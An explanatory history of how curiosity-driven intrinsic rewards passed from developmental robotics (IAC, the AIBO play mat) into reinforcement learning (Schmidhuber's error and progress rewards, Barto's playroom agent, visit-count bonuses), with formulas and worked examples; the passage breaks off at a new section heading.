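# How curiosity passed from developmental robotics into mainstream reinforcement learning

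## What is developmental robotics, and why did it want curious machines?

Developmental robotics builds robots that acquire skills step by step, as children do. The field, which some of its members prefer to call epigenetic robotics, took shape around 2000, when roboticists, neuroscientists and developmental psychologists began to hold joint meetings. Many of them came to think that such a robot needs something like curiosity, a reason to try things out when nobody has set it a task. From about 2015, researchers in deep reinforcement learning, who train neural networks by trial and error, adopted the idea for a narrower purpose, finding rewards that occur too rarely to learn from. By then the roboticists had already encountered some of the ways curious machines can go wrong. It is not obvious whether the researchers who adopted their algorithms also learned of their warnings.

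### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In the usual set-up, described by Barto (2012) in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, an agent acts, its actions change the state of its environment, and at each step a "critic" scores the result with a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning changes the policy to raise the return, the sum of the rewards the agent can expect from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less.

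In a simple example, a robot starts at one end of a corridor with three doors and a charger behind the last one. At each door it can press a left or a right button. The correct button opens the door, the wrong one sends the robot back to the start, and the only reward is one point for reaching the charger. A robot that presses at random gets there after 14 presses on average, and can then start learning from the reward. Because the last press earned the point, the spot in front of the third door becomes worth reaching, then the spot in front of the second, and the policy improves backwards from the charger.

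With twenty doors, the same robot needs about two million random presses on average (2²¹ − 2) to find the charger once. Until then every return is zero, so the learning method has no basis for choosing one policy over another. This is the problem of rare rewards. Faster computers make a few more doors manageable, but they don't solve the problem, because each added door roughly doubles the number of presses needed.

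One solution is to reward the robot for something else in the meantime, for instance by giving it a small reward whenever it goes through a door it has seldom used. The robot then gets a reward at the fifth door, long before it can reach the charger. RL researchers call the reward that comes from the task extrinsic, and a reward that the agent computes from its own learning or experience intrinsic. They call an intrinsic reward an exploration bonus when they add it to the extrinsic one to encourage exploration. The term goes back at least to work by Richard Sutton in 1991.

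An agent can reward itself, although the textbook diagram shows rewards arriving from the environment. Barto thinks the diagram misleads people, because the "agent" is only the component that learns from reward, and the "environment" is everything else, including the rest of the robot. The critic belongs inside the machine, as an animal's reward system belongs inside its brain. Learning works the same way wherever the reward comes from, a point Jürgen Schmidhuber had already made in 1991 about his own curious programs. So curiosity could in principle move from one research community to another with a different reward formula but the same learning method.

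### A robot without a task

Developmental roboticists started from how minds develop, rather than from the problem of rare rewards. In April 2000 about thirty researchers met at Michigan State University for a workshop on development and learning, funded by the US National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA. The resulting white paper, *Computational Autonomous Mental Development* (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, 2000), asked for $70 million over five years. It promised mobile robots that would run continuously for half a year or longer and reach a mental age of about six months on a standard test of infant development. It also predicted an industry that could one day be as large as the car and computer industries of the time combined. Its chapter on impacts covers the understanding of the mind, household chores such as watching a baby, jobs and medicine, but has no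 entry for risks.

A shorter statement, *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, followed in *Science* in January 2001. In it, Weng, McClelland and colleagues contrasted two ways of building a machine. In what they call manual development, an engineer starts from a task, designs a representation of it and writes a program. Machine learning, as they saw it, only tunes the parameters of a representation that a human has already designed. In autonomous development, the engineer designs a body and a general "developmental program" and switches the robot on. People then raise the robot by interacting with it. The engineer does not know which tasks the robot's future owners will teach it. The robot has to form its own representations, learn while it acts, and build complex skills on simpler ones, as a child must learn to hold a pen before learning to write.

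Their example was SAIL, a robot at Michigan State. After a person pushed it "for a walk" along the corridors of a large building, it could steer itself through similar corridors. A human "robot-sitter" let it explore and pressed a "good" or "bad" button to encourage or discourage what it did.

The *Science* article does not use the word curiosity, but its plan needs something like it. A programmer who does not know the tasks cannot write a reward for them. The two buttons can shape a behaviour once the robot shows it, but they give the robot no reason to try anything in the first place, and no one will supervise a robot for every minute of a six-month infancy. To address this, Huang and Weng had added novelty to the value system of a developmental robot by 2002. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) asked whether a machine could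 have the drive that seems to make exploration rewarding for children, and proposed an algorithm called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity.

By then the field had institutions of its own. Its journal, *IEEE Transactions on Autonomous Mental Development* (TAMD), first appeared in May 2009, and the editor-in-chief's opening editorial, *Autonomous Mental Development* (Zhang, 2009), describes how it came about. The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, had set up a technical committee on the subject in 2004. Committee members helped run two annual conferences, the International Conference on Development and Learning (ICDL) and the International Conference on Epigenetic Robotics (EpiRob), and the community had filled five special issues of other journals in 2006 and 2007. Zhang invited papers from psychology, biology, medicine and philosophy as well as engineering, and asked for writing that outsiders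 could follow. A machine-learning researcher could still have a full career without reading any of this work, but the two fields had some contact. Barto and two colleagues, for example, presented their work on intrinsically motivated RL at the 2004 ICDL meeting.

### What the psychologists had found

The roboticists took their idea of curiosity from a debate in psychology. In the first half of the twentieth century, most theories explained behaviour by drives such as hunger or pain, deficits that the organism acts to remove. Exploration was hard to explain this way. A hungry rat may look over something new before it eats, and monkeys shut in a box worked for up to 19 hours to open a door and see into the next room. Some psychologists responded by adding a drive to explore or a drive to manipulate.

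Robert White objected in 1959 that exploration is rewarding in itself and, unlike hunger, is not a response to a disturbance that the body needs to correct. He linked it to effectance, his term for the urge to have an effect on one's surroundings. Harvard University's *Robert Winthrop White* recounts that White treated competence as a basic human drive when psychoanalysts focused mainly on sex and aggression.

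Daniel Berlyne, at the University of Toronto, asked what makes one thing more interesting than another. He surveyed the experiments in *Curiosidad y exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970), the Spanish version of a 1966 article in *Science*. Adults looked longer at the more complex of two simple figures, but as the figures became still more complex, their looking time peaked and then fell. This peak shifts with age. Newborns preferred a two-by-two checkerboard to finer ones, eight-week-olds preferred a medium pattern, and twenty-week-olds preferred a 24-by-24 board. Eyesight alone does not explain this, since eight-week-olds can already tell the finest board from plain grey.

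The peak also moves with the animal's state. In one of Berlyne's experiments, rats could press a bar to change the light. Rats injected with saline pressed 11.7 times per session for an unfamiliar change and 4.8 times for a familiar one. Rats on methamphetamine pressed 3.9 times for the unfamiliar change and 9.0 times for the familiar one. Berlyne proposed that a stimulus is most rewarding when it raises arousal by a moderate amount, and that an already agitated animal passes that point quickly. If so, no fixed amount of novelty is "interesting", which makes interest harder to write into a program.

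Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi made a similar claim about skill. He used the word "flow" for the pleasure of an activity that is slightly harder than what the person can already do. Oudeyer and Smith (2016), in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*, illustrate the shared idea with an observation by Jean Piaget. A four-month-old holding a rattle moves by accident, hears the noise, gets excited, moves more, and ends up shaking the rattle on purpose. Older infants ignore rattles because they can predict everything a rattle does.

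The psychology that roboticists borrowed was less settled than their use of it suggests. Writing much later in *Psychological Review*, Rachit Dubey of Princeton still found theories of curiosity divided. Some held that we are most attracted to the newest and most uncertain things, and others that we prefer a moderate level of novelty and uncertainty. Engineers inherited both views. Rewarding a moderate level is harder to program than rewarding whatever is newest, which takes one line of code, because someone has to decide what counts as moderate.

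### Rewards for knowledge and rewards for competence

By 2008 there were about a dozen curious robots and programs, built on different definitions of intrinsic motivation. Oudeyer and Kaplan tried to classify them in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, and their scheme is still the one usually used. They began by distinguishing "intrinsic" from "internal", which had been confused. A child who does homework to escape punishment has an external reason. A child who does it to get a dream job years later has an internal reason, but is still extrinsically motivated, because the homework is a means to something else. Only a child who enjoys the problems is intrinsically motivated.

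They wanted a test for machines that did not depend on enjoyment, and they took it from Berlyne. A motivation is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what the robot expected and what it saw, regardless of what the information means. By this test, a drive to seek surprising situations of any kind is intrinsic, but a drive to keep the battery full is not, even though it arises inside the robot, because it works only if the designer has marked one signal as the battery. This definition did reach RL. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey, gives it almost word for word and also uses the example of a student doing mathematics homework.

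Within these limits Oudeyer and Kaplan separate rewards based on knowledge from rewards based on competence. Knowledge-based rewards depend on how well the robot predicts. The robot has a forward model, a learned predictor of what will follow from an action, and its prediction error is the distance between the predicted and the actual outcome:

E(t) = ‖predicted outcome − actual outcome‖

The simplest reward of this kind is proportional to the error, r = C · E(t), where C is a constant. Suppose the robot pushes a ball, predicts that it will roll 10 centimetres, and sees it roll 30. The error is 20, so the reward is 20C. Once the model has learned how the ball rolls, the same push brings almost no reward, and the robot has reason to push something else.

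Competence-based rewards depend on how well the robot reaches goals that it has set itself. After each attempt at a goal g it measures the miss:

l(g, t) = ‖result reached − goal‖

One such reward is proportional to the robot's improvement since its previous attempt, r = C · (l(g, previous attempt) − l(g, t)). If the robot tries to roll the ball onto a mark and misses by 12 centimetres, then by 7 the next time, its reward is 5C. It gets no reward for a goal that it always hits or always misses by the same distance. This is Oudeyer and Kaplan's version of flow, and it appeals to engineers because nobody has to decide in advance how difficult a goal should be. The same method works for knowledge, where a robot can be rewarded for its learning progress, the fall in its prediction error.

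Prediction and competence often go together, but a robot might learn exactly when a lift will arrive without ever learning to call it. Some rewards are also hard to classify. Oudeyer and Kaplan classify empowerment under knowledge, although it measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later sense, which seems closer to competence. They also add a third, smaller class of rewards for patterns among the robot's present sensations, such as sight and sound changing together. In 2008 they judged competence-based rewards largely unexplored, and they deliberately did not examine what behaviour each formula would produce in a real robot.

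### Goals of its own, and the matter of harm

An agent that invents, chooses and pursues its own goals is called autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". Csikszentmihalyi used the word for activities that people pursue for their own sake, and AI researchers later applied it to agents. Competence-based rewards depend on progress towards a goal, so an agent that isn't given goals has to invent its own.

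Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. Safe exploration is the problem of trying new actions while learning without causing serious harm. Curiosity is relevant to both because of the definition that Oudeyer and Kaplan took from Berlyne. If an intrinsic reward ignores what signals mean, a robot gets as much reward from a cup that shatters unexpectedly as from a ball that bounces unexpectedly. Something else has to stop the robot from breaking cups, perhaps a weak arm, a second reward, or a person with a "bad" button.

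Oudeyer and Smith distinguish models that use information-seeking as an exploration bonus, to help with a task, from models in which it is the primary reward. In the first kind, somebody has chosen the task, and a large enough task reward can outweigh the bonus. A robot driven only by curiosity has no such task, so it is hard to say what its designers intend, beyond hoping that it will learn something useful.

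## How did the first curiosity algorithms work?

The first curious programs are about ten years older than developmental robotics. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed them around 1990 at the Technical University of Munich, using neural networks that learned by trial and error in small simulated worlds. He revised the reward formula within about a year to fix a flaw. Roboticists revised it again after 2000 so that it would work on a robot with several things to do.

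### Reward for error

Schmidhuber's design has two main networks, a controller that chooses the actions and a model network. The model network, a forward model, learns to predict what the controller will sense next, including "pain" signals that the controller should avoid. The controller can use these predictions to find which changes to its connections would reduce pain.

Schmidhuber (1990), in *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, let both networks learn at the same time, so that the model would learn mainly about the parts of the world that the controller visits. He noted that a controller that learns from a poor model may settle on a few useless actions, and because it never tries anything else, the model never learns what other actions would do. One remedy was to add some randomness to the actions. Another was to reward actions that increase the model's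 knowledge of the world, which he wrote would require the model network to "model its own ignorance".

Because knowledge is hard to measure, Schmidhuber's first implementation measured the model's prediction error instead. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) restates the idea as a reward that the controller gets whenever the model's prediction and the outcome disagree. Any RL method will then steer the controller towards situations that the model predicts badly. Once the model has learned to predict a situation, the reward disappears and the controller moves on, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

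Rewarding prediction error works only if the error falls with practice. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, conceded that the 1990 version had "implicitly and optimistically" assumed this. Error stays high, and the rewards continue, where the world is random or the pattern is too complicated for the predictor. For example, a controller that can toss a coin will collect rewards from the coin for as long as it runs.

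### Reward for improvement

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. He wanted a program that wouldn't waste time on things its model already predicted well or on things it was unlikely to get better at predicting. Rewarding error prevents only the first kind of waste.

The program now needs an estimate of how much it is improving. Schmidhuber added a "confidence module", which learns how reliable the model's predictions are in each situation. In its simplest form this is a table of past failures. If the model has been wrong 3 times out of 10 in some situation, the entry is 0.3. A neural network can do the same job by learning how large the model's error usually is. At each step the model makes a prediction, the controller acts, and both the model and the confidence module learn from the outcome. The reward is then

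r = external reward + (estimated error before the update − estimated error after it)

If the estimate falls from 0.30 to 0.27, the curiosity part of the reward is 0.03. If the estimate rises, that part is negative. For a coin toss, the estimate fluctuates around a constant level, so gains and losses cancel out over time.

The controller learned from these rewards by Q-learning, a standard RL method that estimates how much long-run reward will follow each action in each situation. The program can therefore pass through situations it already knows to reach one where its model will improve. Schmidhuber also described a variant without the confidence module, in which another network learns to predict how much each experience will change the model's output. The size of the expected change is the reward. Random outcomes change the output in opposite directions at different times, so the expected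 change is close to zero.

He tested the first version in a simulated world with 100 states, which reacted to the agent in partly random and partly predictable ways. He measured how well the model predicted the predictable reactions. With the new reward, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent soon concentrated on states where its model could still improve. The tenfold figure is the best case, and the paper gives no average over repeated runs. He also compared the new reward only with random search, so the result shows that this kind of curiosity is better than none, but not that rewarding improvement is better than rewarding error.

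*Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) illustrates the argument for rewarding improvement with an agent that lives among red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box holds a generator of random noise. A reward for error would lead the agent to the blue boxes, while a reward for improvement can teach it a simple policy of opening the next unopened red box. The agent can follow this policy without knowing what is inside, so a reward for improvement can guide it to places it has never seen.

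In 1995 Schmidhuber and two colleagues tried a third measure, how much an observation changes the probabilities that the program assigns to future events. He later extended the idea into a general theory of compression progress. In all this work he assumed that a better model of the world is worth having, and in 2005 he wrote that he would not worry that "curiosity may kill the cat".

### From a single activity to many

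In 2007, Oudeyer and colleagues sorted the existing systems into three groups. Every system has one component that predicts what will happen and another that predicts how wrong the first will be. The groups differ in how their systems use the expected error to choose an action.

Systems that maximise error pick the action with the largest expected error. Examples include Huang and Weng's novelty-seeking robot and the early work of Barto's group. The method is efficient when everything in the environment is learnable and the noise is the same everywhere, but an ordinary room doesn't meet these conditions. Oudeyer and colleagues imagined a robot that repeatedly drives into a wall at speed because it cannot predict the bounce. They noted that this habit could be dangerous as well as useless. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but to predict it the robot would need to know every physical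 property of its body and the wall. An outcome can therefore be unlearnable for a particular robot without being random. An earlier paper, *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004), used the example of a television showing "snow", which such a robot would watch for hours. Researchers now call this trap the noisy-TV problem.

Systems that maximise progress compare the error they expect next with their average error in the recent past. A robot using this method soon leaves the television, because its error there doesn't fall. *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2004) described another problem. A robot's error is high while it bumps around against a wall and low when it stops and looks at the wall. The formula counts this drop as progress, although the robot has learned nothing. The robot could get the same effect in front of the television by opening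 and closing its eyes. Kaplan and Oudeyer's earlier system avoided this problem only because its robot had a single activity, moving its head and predicting where bright spots would appear.

The remedy is to compare errors only between similar situations. When the robot closes its eyes, it should compare its error with the error it made the last time its eyes were closed, and it will find no progress. In 2007 Oudeyer and colleagues credited this idea to Schmidhuber's 1991 system, which treated two situations as similar only if they were the same state of its grid world. In 2004 they had put his work in the second group and stated that nobody had tested such methods with noise. That was a mistake, because random reactions were a central part of his experiment.

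Oudeyer and colleagues still had reasons to think Schmidhuber's version would fail on a robot. With real sensors, no two situations are numerically identical. Schmidhuber also compared the error just before and just after a single experience, so chance strongly affects the result. And his formula needs a model that learns slowly. A program that memorises each example at once will have zero error on that example afterwards, so even pure noise will look like progress. Schmidhuber had suggested that a neural network could carry over what it learned about progress from one situation to similar ones, but Oudeyer and colleagues doubted that this would work when progress changes so quickly.

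### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, step by step

Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC) was designed to compare similar situations without telling the robot which ones are similar. The robot stores examples, each recording what it sensed, the numbers that defined its action, and what it sensed next. As examples come in, the algorithm divides the sensorimotor space (all possible combinations of sensor readings and actions) into regions.

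At first there is only one region. Once it holds more than a set number of examples (250 in the 2004 simulation), the algorithm cuts it in two. It chooses the dimension and the value that leave the outcomes within each part as uniform as possible. For instance, if a toy stops at low-pitched sounds and jumps at high-pitched ones, a cut by pitch sorts the outcomes better than a cut by driving speed. The algorithm later cuts each new region in the same way. Nobody names the regions, and many would mean little to a human observer.

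Each region has its own predictor, called an expert, which learns only from the examples in that region. In the experiments, each expert simply looked up the most similar example in memory and predicted the same outcome. Separate experts protect the robot from forgetting, because what it learns about biting cannot overwrite what it knows about looking.

After every action, the expert responsible for it adds its squared error to the region's list. The algorithm smooths the list by averaging, typically over the last 25 errors, and compares the average with its value typically 15 entries earlier. Learning progress is the fall in mean error:

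LP(t) = mean error at (t − 15) − mean error at t

Here t counts the robot's visits to this region, not clock time. If the robot does something else for an hour and comes back, the list continues where it stopped. When a region splits, both parts inherit its list, so the robot can judge its progress in each straight away.

To choose an action, the robot samples possible actions, finds the region each would fall into, and assumes that progress there will continue at its latest rate. It then carries out the action with the highest expected progress, except that some of the time, typically 35% in the 2007 paper, it acts at random. The random actions are necessary because a region the robot never visits gets no new errors, so its measured progress would stay at the last value and the robot would never detect that the region had become worth visiting.

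Oudeyer and colleagues mention in a footnote that a designer can also use IAC alongside a task by adding learning progress to other rewards, each with its own weight. They did not do this in their experiments.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot has divided its world into three regions. In the first the outcomes are random, in the second the robot is learning, and in the third it can already predict almost everything.

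| Region | Mean error 15 visits ago | Mean error now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Learnable | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mastered | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

A robot that maximises error chooses the noise, because its error of 0.50 is the largest. It would have made the same choice earlier, when the error in the learnable region was 0.40. If the error from the noise had been 0.30, the robot would have practised in the learnable region until the error there fell below 0.30, then switched permanently to the noise.

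A robot that compares its error at each moment with its error the moment before does no better. If it moves from the noise to the mastered region, its error drops from 0.50 to 0.01. That counts as progress of 0.49, more than twice the real progress available in the learnable region. Leaving the mastered region then looks like a loss, so the robot stays until a random action takes it back to the noise, where it can register the same false progress again by returning.

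IAC chooses the learnable region, with progress of 0.20. As the robot improves there, the reward shrinks. If the error falls from 0.20 to 0.05 over the next 15 visits, progress is 0.15, and once the error levels off, progress is zero. The robot then has no reason to prefer any of the three regions until a random action or a new cut reveals a place where the error is falling. Oudeyer and colleagues call such a place a progress niche. What counts as a niche depends on the robot's body, learning method and existing knowledge, and each niche disappears as the robot learns.

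The zero in the first row of the table is idealised. Suppose the error in the noisy region is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. The mean is 0.50, but two averages of 25 errors, taken 15 visits apart, will often differ by about 0.1 by chance. That is half of the true progress in the learnable region, and enough to hide slow learning. The 2004 version compared averages of 150 errors, taken 150 visits apart, which reduces the chance difference to about 0.06 but requires 300 visits for a full comparison instead of about 40. A reward based on progress therefore takes many predictions to compute, while a reward based on error takes only one.

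### A simulated robot and an unpredictable toy

Oudeyer and his colleagues first tested IAC on a simulated robot, a box on two wheels in a room with a toy. At each step the robot set the speed of each wheel and the frequency of a sound, on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicted how far away the toy would be afterwards. Sounds below about 0.33 made the toy move at random. Sounds in the middle range made it stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot drove. Sounds above about 0.67 made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. The robot was given none of this information, not even that one of its three settings was a sound.

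For the first 250 steps, the robot produced all sounds equally often. The algorithm then divided its examples by sound frequency, separating those where the toy jumped from the rest. The robot concentrated on high sounds, where its prediction error was falling fastest. Its occasional random actions added examples to the other group, which the algorithm then split into those where the toy moved at random and those where it stood still. Once the robot could predict the jumping toy, it turned to the middle sounds and explored how its wheel speeds changed its distance from the toy. Over the 5,000-step run, it rarely chose to make the toy move at random.

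The researchers compared IAC with an error maximiser and with random action, repeating the simulation 100 times. Every 100 actions, they tested how well the robot predicted distances in the middle range, the only part of the world with something complicated to learn. The error maximiser spent its time in situations where there was nothing to learn. Random action was ahead of IAC at first because a third of its actions fell in the middle range, while the IAC robot was still busy with the jumping toy. After about 3,000 actions, IAC moved to the middle range, spent 85% of its time there and overtook random action. On average, it reached its final level of accuracy about 2.6 times sooner than random action.

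The gain in speed is clearer than the gain in accuracy. In a typical run the error settled at 0.090 with IAC and 0.096 with random action, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of IAC's final error across runs, which was 0.009. Random action also led early on, so a robot with time for only 2,000 actions would have learned more about the middle range by acting at random, because IAC starts with the easy material even when it isn't needed.

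### The Playground Experiment

For the second test, Oudeyer and his colleagues put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite or hit. The robot couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, hit with a leg, and crouch to bite. Five numbers controlled these movements: two for the direction of the head, two for the strength and angle of the blow, and one for the depth of the crouch. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether it saw a toy, whether it had something in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot did not know that biting works only when it faces a toy it can bite. It could detect that it had hit something only if it was looking in the right direction.

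Each action took about a second, and the toys came to rest before the next action began, so no action affected later ones. A run lasted nearly a day. The robot had no task, and therefore no task score, so the researchers followed its development as a psychologist might, by recording what it did most often and when this changed.

In the run they describe in detail, the robot began with random movements and rarely touched anything. Then it stopped biting and hitting and only moved its head. Next it spent a period biting in all directions, then a period hitting in all directions. After that it looked closely at the area around one toy, learning how the toy entered and left its field of view. It then started to bite the toy that could be bitten, and finally to hit the toy that could be hit. The order matches the number of settings each activity involves, which is two for looking, three for biting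 and four for hitting.

Other runs on the real robot seemed to follow similar patterns, but each took a day, which was too slow for collecting statistics. So the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, fitted a statistical model of the play mat to them, and ran IAC 200 times in this model. In every run the robot reached a period in which it repeatedly bit the right toy, and in 78% of runs it also reached one in which it repeatedly hit the right toy, although nobody had given it either goal. In 34% of runs it followed the complete sequence, in which it looked first, then bit and hit aimlessly, and later did both with good aim.

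Oudeyer and colleagues consider 34% high, because the stages could have come in many different orders. They compare the exceptions to infants who crawl before they sit. But they do not present IAC as a model of child development, and they expect children to have many other drives. They point out that random action would produce no distinct stages, but they report no runs on the play mat with an error maximiser or another kind of curiosity for comparison. Movements with fewer settings may be easier to learn first under many methods, so it is hard to tell how much of the sequence comes from the reward for progress.

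The designers had also made the robot's world much simpler than a child's. They supplied the three movements, reduced the senses to three yes-or-no signals, and stuck black-and-white tags on the toys so that the robot could detect them. They acknowledged that the space was simple and that they did not know how to compare progress between activities that need different kinds of representation. In *R-IAC*, Baranes and Oudeyer (2009) later reworked the algorithm as a method for choosing training examples when large parts of the space are unlearnable.

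Another limit was that the IAC robot considered only the progress it expected from its next action, whereas Schmidhuber's 1991 program had used Q-learning to seek progress in the long run. Oudeyer and colleagues chose this simplification so that they could study the reward without the side effects of a complicated learning method. It did little harm on the play mat, because every toy was always within reach. But in a corridor with several doors, the same robot would have no reason to open the first door to get to something learnable behind the third. The researchers expected to need more powerful RL methods for such cases, and they pointed to the work of Barto and his colleagues as a source.

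## By what route did curiosity reach mainstream reinforcement learning?

Curiosity reached mainstream RL by more than one route. Schmidhuber's programs of 1990 and 1991 used RL from the start, and roboticists took up the idea about ten years later. In 2004 Barto's group presented a version of it at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. Learning theorists had separately developed exploration bonuses based on how often an agent had tried each action. The deep RL researchers who began writing about "intrinsic motivation" around 2015 drew on both traditions.

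### An agent in a playroom

Barto and his colleagues wrote up one experiment for two audiences. *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills* (Barto, Singh and Chentanez, 2004) presented it to developmental researchers at ICDL. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) presented the same results at NIPS, with the full algorithm.

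The agent lives in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks that turn music on and off. It moves an eye, a hand and a marker, and it can use an object only when both the eye and the hand are on it. The monkey cries out if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is playing. Making it cry out takes 14 steps, because the agent can't tell the blocks apart in the dark. The agent has to turn on the light, find the blue block, start the music, turn off the light and kick the ball into the bell.

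The designers built in one preference, which was that changes in light and sound are interesting. The first time such an event happens, the agent sets up an "option" for it. An option is a skill that works like a subroutine, with a policy for bringing the event about, a set of states in which the skill can start, and a rule for when it stops. The agent also learns a model of each option, which predicts what will happen if it uses the skill. When an interesting event occurs, the intrinsic reward is

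r = C · (1 − p)

where C is a constant and p is the probability that the option's model gave to the event. If the model gave the light a 10% chance of coming on, the reward is 0.9C. Once practice has raised the prediction to 95%, the reward is 0.05C. By then the agent has a reliable way of switching on the light, and it moves on to something else. The intrinsic reward influences only what the agent chooses to practise. Each skill learns separately from whether it reaches its own event, and all the skills can learn from the same experience at once.

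The agent learned to work the light first, then the music, and the monkey last. It learned the harder skills fairly quickly once it had the easier ones. It kept using the light switch after becoming "bored" with it, because the light was a step towards the music. In a second test, the agent got an extrinsic reward whenever the monkey cried out. Averaged over 100 runs, an agent with both intrinsic and extrinsic rewards learned this task much more easily than one with the extrinsic reward alone.

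The test favored curiosity. Setting off the monkey involved the light, the music and the bell, so by marking changes in light and sound as interesting, the designers had in effect marked the intermediate steps. The curious agent was compared only with an agent that had no intrinsic reward. Because the reward depends on prediction error, an event that stays unpredictable would keep producing reward, as in Schmidhuber's first design.

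The two papers describe the background to the work differently. In the ICDL paper, Barto and colleagues complained that developmental approaches had been "slow to penetrate the mainstream of the machine learning community", and they blamed the lack of a mathematical formulation. They cited Huang and Weng, and Kaplan and Oudeyer, on novelty and curiosity, but noted that these roboticists did not build on the mathematics of RL. In the NIPS version, Chentanez and colleagues left out Huang and Weng, and cited Kaplan and Oudeyer only for the general argument that an agent needs a long period of development. They named neuroscience as their most direct inspiration, especially the finding that dopamine cells respond to new stimuli and stop responding as the stimuli become familiar. Barto later gave a different account, writing that the project began when he and his colleagues saw what they could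 do with some new RL methods, including options.

The first curious agent that this group took to NIPS owed only part of its design to robotics. The group also offered its method to roboticists. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Stout, Konidaris and Barto recommended it as a framework for developmental robots. In *Reinforcement Learning of Hierarchical Skills on the Sony Aibo robot*, Soni and Singh moved it from simulation to the robot dog that Oudeyer and his colleagues had used on their play mat. *Intrinsically Motivated Hierarchical Skill Learning in Structured Environments* (Vigorito and Barto, 2010) appeared in the roboticists' own journal, TAMD, and presented a method for learning about an environment as fast as possible.

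### Schmidhuber's claim to priority

In 2005 Schmidhuber described both groups' work as "variants or approximations" of his own principles. He classed the playroom agent under his 1990 principle of rewarding prediction error. He wrote that Kaplan and Oudeyer had also started with that principle and had only recently switched to his 1991 principle of rewarding improvement in prediction.

His dates are right, and Barto's group did not dispute them. At ICDL they called his work closely related, but said that he had left it "in a very preliminary state" and that it predated the RL methods they were using. They added to his reward a way of storing what the agent learns as skills, so that it can build one skill on another. His description of Kaplan and Oudeyer is less accurate. He cites their 2004 paper for its use of prediction errors, but its title is *Maximizing Learning Progress*.

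Schmidhuber was also not the first to give a program something like curiosity. Barto mentions Douglas Lenat's AM, a 1976 program that directed its search with hand-written rules about what is interesting. Schmidhuber's stronger claim is to have made curiosity a reward that an ordinary RL method can maximise, and later researchers in both communities cite him for this.

### Counting visits and measuring progress

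The theorists who counted visits asked instead how long an agent must explore before it can be confident that its policy is nearly the best possible. *Exploration in Model-based Reinforcement Learning by Empirically Estimating Learning Progress*, a 2012 NIPS paper by Lopes, Lang and colleagues, summarises the answers. E³, by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, and R-MAX, by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, treat an action in a given state as "unknown" until the agent has tried it there m times. R-MAX assumes that every unknown action brings the highest possible reward, so the agent tries it. If m is large enough, the number of steps on which the agent does clearly worse than the best policy grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. That number can grow exponentially if the agent explores by choosing actions at random some of the time.

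The guarantee is expensive. For a world of only 10 states and 5 actions, conservative settings require m to be more than a million. Later methods replaced the threshold with a bonus that shrinks as the number of visits N grows. Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman used

bonus = β / √N

where β is a constant, so the bonus halves between the first visit and the fourth, and after 100 visits it is a tenth of what it was. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng's "Bayesian exploration bonus" shrinks faster, as β / (1 + N). The reward for seldom-used doors in the corridor of the first section works in the same way.

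These formulas don't depend on a theory of child development. E³ and R-MAX were also published by 2002, before Oudeyer and his colleagues published IAC, so they cannot be based on it. But the two traditions shared a researcher, Singh, who worked on both E³ and the playroom agent.

Lopes worked at INRIA in Bordeaux with Oudeyer, a co-author of the 2012 paper. They and two colleagues in Berlin pointed out that a count measures how much data an agent has, but not whether the agent has learned anything from it. Counting fails if the world changes, or if some part of it is still too hard to learn. In their example, a household robot can't learn to repair a cupboard until it knows how to handle tools, however often it tries.

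They replaced the count with learning progress. For each action in each state, the agent compares two models, one trained on all its experiences and one trained without the last k of them (k was 10 in the experiments):

progress = error without the last k experiences − error with them

The agent estimates each error by leaving out one observation at a time and checking how well the rest predict it. It then adds a margin for chance variation. If the last ten experiences made no difference, there is nothing more to learn there for now. In their version of R-MAX, an action stays unknown as long as progress is above a threshold. In their version of the Bayesian bonus, the agent receives

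bonus = β / (1 + 1/√progress)

In a world that doesn't change, expected progress falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of visits, N. The term 1/√progress therefore grows roughly in proportion to N, and the bonus behaves much like β / (1 + N). So where counting works, measuring progress gives nearly the same bonus. Lopes and colleagues also proved that their version of R-MAX keeps the original's guarantee under the standard assumptions.

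They tested both methods in a grid of 25 states, some of them very noisy, with 20 runs per experiment. When they gave the counting methods correct information about the noise, the new methods needed moderately more steps but found the same best policy without that information. When they gave the counting methods random settings, only the new methods still found the best policy. In the last experiment, after 900 steps, they changed how one state on the best path behaved, and only the agents that measured progress detected the change and explored again.

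This was a direct attempt to give an idea from developmental robotics the mathematical form that Barto's group had found missing. The method scales poorly because it needs repeated experience of the same state, which is easy to get in a grid of 25 squares but not from camera images.

### A European project and its circle

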